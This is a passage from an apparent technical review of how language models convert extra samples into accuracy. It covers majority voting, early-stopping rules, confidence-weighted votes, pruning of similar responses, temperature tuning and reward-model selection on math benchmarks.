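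Brown and colleagues read 105 correct responses from the 8B model on GSM8K and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, suggesting that few were lucky guesses. On questions that the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 responses had sound reasoning, and three of the other four came from a question whose official answer was wrong. They did not check responses on MATH, where Lewkowycz and colleagues had found faulty reasoning more often among rare correct answers.

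A good enough scorer can pick out a correct answer that only a few samples reach, which a vote cannot do, and this may explain o1's 93% with re-ranking. However, OpenAI compared re-ranking over 1,000 samples with voting over 64 and did not publish a vote over the same 1,000, so the 10-point difference could come from the scorer, the extra samples or both. With 64 samples, R1 produced a correct answer at least once on 27 of the 30 AIME questions, and majority voting got 26 right, so a perfect scorer would have added only one.

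Scoring matters more in programming, where correct programs rarely match and so can't be counted as votes for the same answer. OpenAI entered a model based on o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when test cases and a learned scorer were used to choose its submissions, compared with an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362.

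### More votes or a longer chain

A fair test of voting compares it with other methods that use the same number of tokens. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for earlier models, with a limit of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency generally matched or beat more elaborate methods, including debates between several copies of a model. In a debate, each copy reads the others' answers, and the answers became less varied with every round, a problem that independent samples avoid. One exception was a number puzzle, on which GPT-4 did much better with a tree search over partial solutions than with voting.

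A reasoning model can use extra tokens to lengthen one chain instead of sampling more chains. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared the two methods on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, lengthening a chain by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, splitting the tokens among parallel chains gave around 22% more accuracy than lengthening one chain. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that lengthening a chain in the same way stopped helping at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Beyond 12,000 tokens, extra length lowered accuracy overall.

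These results favour voting, but forcing a model to continue after it has finished is a weak form of longer reasoning. A model trained to use a longer budget might do better. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested another alternative, in which the model writes several solutions in sequence and can see the earlier ones. Independent samples again did better. The paper proposes three possible reasons: the vote itself helps, long inputs hurt, or seeing earlier answers makes the model explore less.

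*Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that accuracy also varied substantially with how the same budget was split between the length and number of responses. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Longer responses, more parallel responses and more rounds of revision each raised accuracy up to a limit, and combining all three on a wider set of olympiad problems raised it further.

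Voting does badly when a single response has no realistic chance of being right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how reliably models carry out long sequences of simple steps. It compared Gemma 3 using a chain of thought with a majority vote over many of the model's direct answers, which used the same number of tokens in total. The vote barely improved on a single direct answer and fell far short of the chain of thought.

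DeepSeek reports a similar result on competition problems from 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Voting over 16 GPT-4o responses brought minimal improvement, although it takes about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. Voting therefore could not replace training in reasoning, but because R1 and GPT-4o are different models, the comparison does not show how a reasoning model should use its tokens.

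Revising an answer can also improve accuracy more than voting if the model is good at finding its own mistakes. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematical questions with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.8% with one reasoning chain, 84.4% with voting and 89.6% after revising its own answers. Three smaller open models gained 9 to 10 points from voting but lost accuracy when they revised their answers.

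*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a theory of when voting wins at equal cost. In its example, a response with a thinking budget of b fails with probability

$$0.08 + 0.22\,e^{-b}.$$

At a thinking budget of b = 1, a response fails 16.1% of the time, and more thinking cannot bring this below 8%. In a vote over k responses with b = 1 each, a shared cause may make them all succeed or all fail together in a fraction ρ of cases. Extra votes can remove the independent failures but not the shared ones, so the failure rate cannot fall below 16.1% × ρ. This floor is 3.2% when ρ = 0.2, and voting is then more accurate than a single chain with k times the budget, but when ρ = 0.5 the floor is just over 8% and the single chain is more accurate.

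On a benchmark, the shared failures are the questions whose most common answer is wrong. At large budgets, voting therefore beats a very long chain if these questions are fewer than the ones the chain would still get wrong. This depends on the model and the task, so the theory is compatible with both sets of experiments.

### Training a model for the vote

Standard training rewards each response separately, so it keeps raising the probability of a correct answer towards 100% even when that answer would already win the vote. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) instead train hardest on questions where a small change in that probability could change the result.

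Their method approximates winning as getting at least m of k votes. If one sample is correct with probability p, the chance of this is

$$\sum_{i=m}^{k}\binom{k}{i}p^i(1-p)^{k-i}.$$

In reinforcement learning, they multiply the usual training signal by the rate at which this chance rises with p:

$$k\binom{k-1}{m-1}p^{m-1}(1-p)^{k-m}.$$

With k = 16 and m = 6, this weight is greatest at p = 1/3 and about a million times smaller at p = 0.9. The model therefore learns almost nothing from questions it already answers correctly most of the time. The method needs no extra samples, but it accounts for the distribution of wrong answers only through the choice of m.

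Ousherovitch and Tewari trained Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, for majority voting and tested it on MATH. After ordinary training on worked solutions, the model scored 21.9% with one sample and 23.9% with a vote over 64. The best version trained for voting, which targeted votes over k = 16 samples, scored 22.4% with one sample and 26.2% with a vote over 64. The version that targeted k = 64 scored only 24.9% with the 64-sample vote, possibly because the training signal becomes noisier as k grows.

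In a majority vote over 16 samples, a model trained with standard reinforcement learning scored 19.2%, and one trained specifically for votes over 4 samples scored 23.0%. The second model led by only 0.6 points when voting over 4 samples, as it was trained to do. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gains are promising but uncertain. The experiments did not include a strong reasoning model.

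Voting helped the ordinary model much less than it helped Minerva 62B in 2022. Minerva's single-sample accuracy on MATH was almost the same, at 21.8%, and voting raised it to 42.0%. Ousherovitch and Tewari argue that standard training concentrates a model's probability on a narrow set of responses, which would leave fewer errors that voting could correct. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

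### AIME after saturation

AIME no longer leaves much room for voting to help. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* scored Grok 4 at 88% on a mix of AIME and similar competitions, 3 points above the previous best. The best mock AIME score listed on Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* page has since reached 100%. At that level, consensus scores cannot separate the leading models, and measuring the value of extra votes requires harder questions.

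Some companies also sell parallel computation. Scientific American reported on a $300-a-month tier of Grok that uses multiple agents. Agents can share or judge each other's work instead of voting, so readers can compare such a system's score with cons@k only if the developer discloses how many responses the system generates and how it chooses the final answer.

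## Reaching the same accuracy with fewer samples, 2023 to 2026

Plain majority voting draws the same number of samples for every question, whether the samples all agree or split the vote. Since 2023, researchers have tried to get more accuracy from each sample in two ways. Stopping rules end the sampling once one answer is far enough ahead, and are meant to return the same answer as a full vote. Other methods change how the model generates responses or how the vote counts them, which can change the winning answer and so raise or lower the voting limit itself.

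### Stopping once the leader is clear

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one sample at a time. After each sample, it estimates how likely it is that the leading answer is truly more probable than the runner-up. Sampling stops when this estimate passes 95% or the number of samples reaches a cap, which was 40 for the reasoning tasks.

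The estimate uses only the two leading answers. Suppose they have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, and let x be the leader's share of the probability that the two answers have between them. Before any votes arrive, the method treats every value of x from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The confidence after the votes is then

$$P\left(x>\tfrac12\right)=\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1}x^{v_1}(1-x)^{v_2}\,dx}{\int_{0}^{1}x^{v_1}(1-x)^{v_2}\,dx}.$$

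If the votes are unanimous, this equals $1-2^{-(v_1+1)}$. Three unanimous votes give 93.75% and four give 96.9%, so a rule with a 95% threshold stops after four. With one dissenting vote the leading answer needs six votes, and with two it needs eight.

The 95% is an average over all the values of x that the prior allows, and the rule does worse on near-ties. If the model gives two answers 55% and 45% of the time, the first four samples all give the less likely answer in 4.1% of cases, and the rule may also stop on that answer at any later check. Even a full vote over 40 samples picks the less likely answer 26% of the time.

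Aggarwal and colleagues tested three models on 17 benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmarks, Adaptive-Consistency scored 73.1% with an average of 13.8 samples per question, compared with 73.2% for a plain majority vote over 40 samples. GPT-3.5 needed an average of 10.0 samples across its benchmarks, but the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7 because its answers agreed less often. The paper gives the saving in mathematics as 3.3 times, although 40 divided by 13.8 is 2.9; 3.3 is probably the average of the ratios for the separate benchmarks. When both methods used about 10 samples per question on GSM8K, Adaptive-Consistency was about 3 points more accurate.

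Aggarwal and colleagues expect the method to fail wherever self-consistency fails. If the first four samples all give the same wrong answer, the rule stops immediately, with 97% confidence that this is the answer the model gives most often. It may well be the most common answer even though it is wrong.

### Waiting for a unanimous batch

*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which uses a simpler test. It draws samples in batches and stops when every answer in a batch is the same. If it reaches the cap on samples without a unanimous batch, it takes a majority vote over all the samples. The batches held 8 samples on MATH, with a cap of 64, and 5 on the other benchmarks, with a cap of 40.

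A wrong stop is unlikely in any one batch. An answer other than the most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so the chance that all eight samples in a batch give that answer is at most 1 in 256, or 0.4%. (The paper gives 0.2%, from a normal approximation that is slightly too low.) For a batch of five, the limit is 3.1%.

The last column of the table shows a plain vote that uses the same average number of samples as early stopping.

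| Model and benchmark | Plain vote at the cap | Early stopping | Average samples | Plain vote, same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MATH | 60.32% | 60.32% | 42.4 of 64 | 59.98% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 89.29% | 89.29% | 8.0 of 40 | 89.07% |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 49.97% | 49.96% | 52.4 of 64 | 49.79% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 85.69% | 85.67% | 14.7 of 40 | 84.82% |
| Llama-2 7B, MATH | 7.68% | 7.68% | 62.5 of 64 | 7.68% |
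| Llama-2 7B, GSM8K | 21.75% | 21.74% | 31.2 of 40 | 21.52% |

Early stopping preserved accuracy almost exactly, but so did a plain vote with fewer samples. GPT-4 lost only 0.22 points on GSM8K when a plain vote used 8 samples instead of 40, because its accuracy had nearly levelled off by then. Much of the reported saving in samples therefore comes from comparing early stopping with a plain vote that used more samples than necessary. The largest advantage of early stopping over a plain vote with the same number of samples was 1.8 points, for Llama-2 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

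The savings on MATH were small because unanimity is a strict requirement. If the leading answer has a probability of 70% and a single rival has the rest, about 21 votes are needed to separate them under the sample-size rule from the Minerva paper. But a batch of eight is unanimous for the leader only 6% of the time, so about 62% of such questions use all 64 samples without a unanimous batch.

### Best-of-∞

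In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) explicitly target the voting limit. Their rule also samples until the leading answer is probably the modal answer, but it accounts for every answer seen so far and leaves some probability for answers that have not yet appeared.

Suppose n samples have produced s different answers with counts $N_1 \ge N_2 \ge \dots \ge N_s$. The method draws 1,000 random sets of answer probabilities that fit these counts, using a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the two-answer calculation above to many answers. An extra entry of 0.3 represents unseen answers. P is the fraction of the draws in which the current leader is the most probable answer, and the method stops when

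$$s\,\frac{P}{1-P}\ \ge\ B.$$

The left side approximates a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes favour the claim that the leader is the modal answer. The factor is about 14 after one vote, 37 after two agreeing votes, 89 after three and 204 after four, but only about 4 after a two-to-one split. With a threshold of B = 100, sampling therefore stops after four unanimous votes, as it does under the 95% rule.

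The experiments covered 11 open models, with at least 80 stored responses per question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI run at its medium setting, accuracy kept rising between k = 10 and k = 100 on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One response | Vote, k = 5 | Voting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.0% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
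| MATH500 | 92.8% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The k = 5 scores come from separate trials in which single responses scored 1 to 3.5 points higher than in the first column, so the table somewhat overstates the gain from k = 1 to k = 5. The limits are estimates, because each is a vote over the stored pool.

On MATH500, adaptive sampling with an average of 3 samples matched the accuracy of a plain vote over 10, and an average of about 10 matched a plain vote over 100. The saving in tokens was smaller, because the responses it skips are mostly to easy questions and tend to be short. Komiyama and colleagues also ran Adaptive-Consistency's two-answer rule on three of the models and found their own rule never worse and sometimes better.

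No stopping rule could take GPT-OSS-20B above 90% on AIME 2025, because its most common answer was wrong on three of the 30 questions. On one of these, none of the 85 stored responses was correct. On another, 14 were correct, but a wrong answer was more common. On a fourth question, 17 correct responses were enough to win the vote because the wrong responses were split among different answers.

Mixing models can change the limit. Phi-4-reasoning has a lower limit than GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, 83.3%, but it gets one of the three questions that GPT-OSS-20B misses. Its most common answer to that question is correct, though only 30% of its responses are. Drawing 70% of the samples from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from Phi-4-reasoning raised the limit to 93.3%, a gain of one question. Good proportions are harder to find in advance. Komiyama and colleagues fitted them on AIME 2024 and tested them on AIME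 2025, where 106 of 165 three-model mixtures matched or beat their best member and the other 59 did worse.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Instead of counting every vote equally, a system can give response j a weight $c_j$ that reflects the model's confidence in it, and choose

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\mathbf{1}[a_j=a].$$

Suppose three responses give a wrong answer with confidence 0.5 each, and two give the right answer with confidence 0.8 each. Weighting the votes by confidence makes the right answer win 1.6 to 1.5, although it would lose a plain vote. If the model is more confident in its mistakes, weighting can overturn a correct majority or make a wrong one harder to beat.

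As k grows, confidence-weighted voting selects the answer with the highest product of probability and average confidence. Weighting can therefore raise the limit that accuracy approaches, but only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong answers *to the same question*. If confidence is only higher on easy questions than on hard ones, weighting multiplies the votes for every answer to a question by about the same amount, so the winner stays the same.

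In 2022, Wang and colleagues had already weighted each PaLM-540B response by its probability, normalised for length so that long responses were not penalised. This gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The normalised probabilities were so similar that each response counted almost equally.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* returned to weighted voting in 2025 with Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency. Newer work also measures confidence differently, for example with self-certainty, a score calculated from the probabilities of all candidate tokens at each step, not only the chosen one. The score is high when these probabilities are far from evenly spread.

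Using a different confidence measure does not always improve accuracy. Komiyama and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer each AIME 2025 question five times and kept the response with the highest average self-certainty. This scored 75.8%, no better than picking one of the five at random (76.3%), while a plain majority vote scored 85.4%. They did not test self-certainty as a vote weight, but a score that cannot pick out correct responses is unlikely to add much as a weight. They note that *Deep Think with Confidence*, by Fu and colleagues (2025), gives more weight to the later part of a response, which might work better. They did not test that version.

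### Pruning responses while the model writes them

A practical drawback of stopping rules for reasoning models is that they have to wait for one batch of responses before deciding whether to start the next, while a plain vote can generate all its responses at the same time. *Slim-SC* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts all the responses together and stops some before they finish.

1. Let every response run for about a minute, because most begin by restating the problem and look alike at first.
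2. Every three seconds, split the new text into "thoughts" at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and convert each thought into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. If a thought is almost identical to one in another response (a cosine similarity above roughly 0.98), drop one of the two responses. One version drops either at random, and another drops the response whose own thoughts are more alike.
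4. Take a majority vote over the responses that finish.

Hong and colleagues compared Slim-SC with plain voting and early stopping on two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B. For each model and benchmark, they used the number of samples, k, at which plain voting was most accurate. Judging by the token counts, k was about 60 for R1-Distill, and about 15 and 8 for QwQ on the two benchmarks below. Each cell gives accuracy, tokens per question and time per question, averaged over three runs. The Slim-SC results are for its diversity-based version.

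| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Early stopping | Slim-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, GPQA Diamond | 63.0%, 421k, 536 s | 62.0%, 262k, 876 s | 62.5%, 278k, 296 s |
| R1-Distill, AIME 2024 | 82.2%, 618k, 942 s | 81.1%, 392k, 1,542 s | 82.2%, 418k, 536 s |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 66.8%, 119k, 312 s | 66.0%, 26k, 315 s | 64.6%, 95k, 250 s |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 83.3%, 105k, 479 s | 80.0%, 47k, 574 s | 84.4%, 104k, 442 s |

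Early stopping used the fewest tokens in all four comparisons but also took the longest. On AIME 2024 with R1-Distill, it cut tokens by 37% but made each question take 64% longer. Slim-SC was the fastest in all four, but it saved almost no tokens with QwQ on AIME 2024 and lost 2.2 points of accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

Pruning near-duplicate responses also changes the vote, because each response counts as a vote. Among the most similar pairs of R1-Distill responses on GPQA Diamond, 45% were both wrong, 30% were both right and 25% were mixed. Pruning duplicates therefore removes more wrong answers than right ones on that benchmark, but it would remove more right answers if a model's correct responses were more alike than its wrong ones. Which responses are pruned seems to matter. On AIME 2024 with QwQ, dropping a response from the *least* similar pair gave 74.4% accuracy, though with a standard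 deviation of 8.3 points.

### Adjusting the temperature

Temperature affects how quickly a vote settles and which answer it settles on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, found that raising the temperature made single responses less accurate but usually made a vote over very many samples more accurate, with the best results often near a temperature of 1.0. With few samples, the best temperature was lower, because a vote takes more samples to settle when the answers vary more.

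Their method draws five samples and measures the gap between the vote shares of the two leading answers. It lowers the temperature by 0.1 if the gap is small, to concentrate the votes, and raises it by 0.1 if the gap is large, to explore more widely. It can adjust the temperature again halfway through the sample budget. The threshold between a small and a large gap is 1.16 divided by the square root of the number of samples, which the paper presents as a 95% confidence test. That calculation treats the two vote shares as independent. But with only two answers, every vote for one is a vote lost to the other, so the confidence at the threshold is about 88%.

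Li, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models on GSM8K and MATH with k = 10, 20 and 40, starting from ten different temperatures. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at k = 40, the adjustment raised the average score over all starting temperatures from 51.8% to 53.2%, but the score at the best starting temperature only from 54.9% to 55.1%. Most other models showed the same pattern. The method mainly helps when the starting temperature is poorly chosen, and adds little if it has already been tuned.

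### Adding a reward model

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses votes to make a shortlist and a reward model to choose from it. It groups k responses by final answer, discards answers whose vote share is below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest average reward. The more responses a reward model scores, the more likely it is to give some rare wrong answer a very high score, and the shortlist guards against this.

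Di and colleagues prove a bound on how far the returned answer can fall short of the correct one. If the correct answer has probability p, the reward model's mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ and its error on the correct answer is $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, then with enough samples the expected shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/p}.$$

The reward model has to be more accurate when the correct answer is rarer. Plain voting can fail however large k becomes. The proof sets the threshold at three-quarters of p, but nobody knows p in practice, so users have to guess the threshold.

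The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate responses and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained for mathematics. With a threshold of 0.5%, an answer needed three votes out of 500 to make the shortlist.

| Benchmark | Plain vote | Highest reward | Best-of-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (k = 500) | 86.4% | 83.6% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2024 (k = 500) | 36.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| GSM8K (k = 2,000) | 82.7% | 83.6% | 85.3% |

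The 16.6-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to five questions, and the reward model produced all of it without the shortlist. On MATH-500, the reward model alone was less accurate than voting, but adding the shortlist raised accuracy to 0.4 points above voting.

Reward models do not always beat the vote on hard problems. In the five-response trials with GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, Komiyama and colleagues found that three general-purpose reward models scored about 80%, against 85.4% for plain voting. Di and colleagues used a specialised reward model and a generator whose most common answer was usually wrong on AIME, so a scorer had far more errors to correct. Their method also saves no samples, because it needs hundreds of responses per question, and in these experiments a model larger than the generator scored each one.
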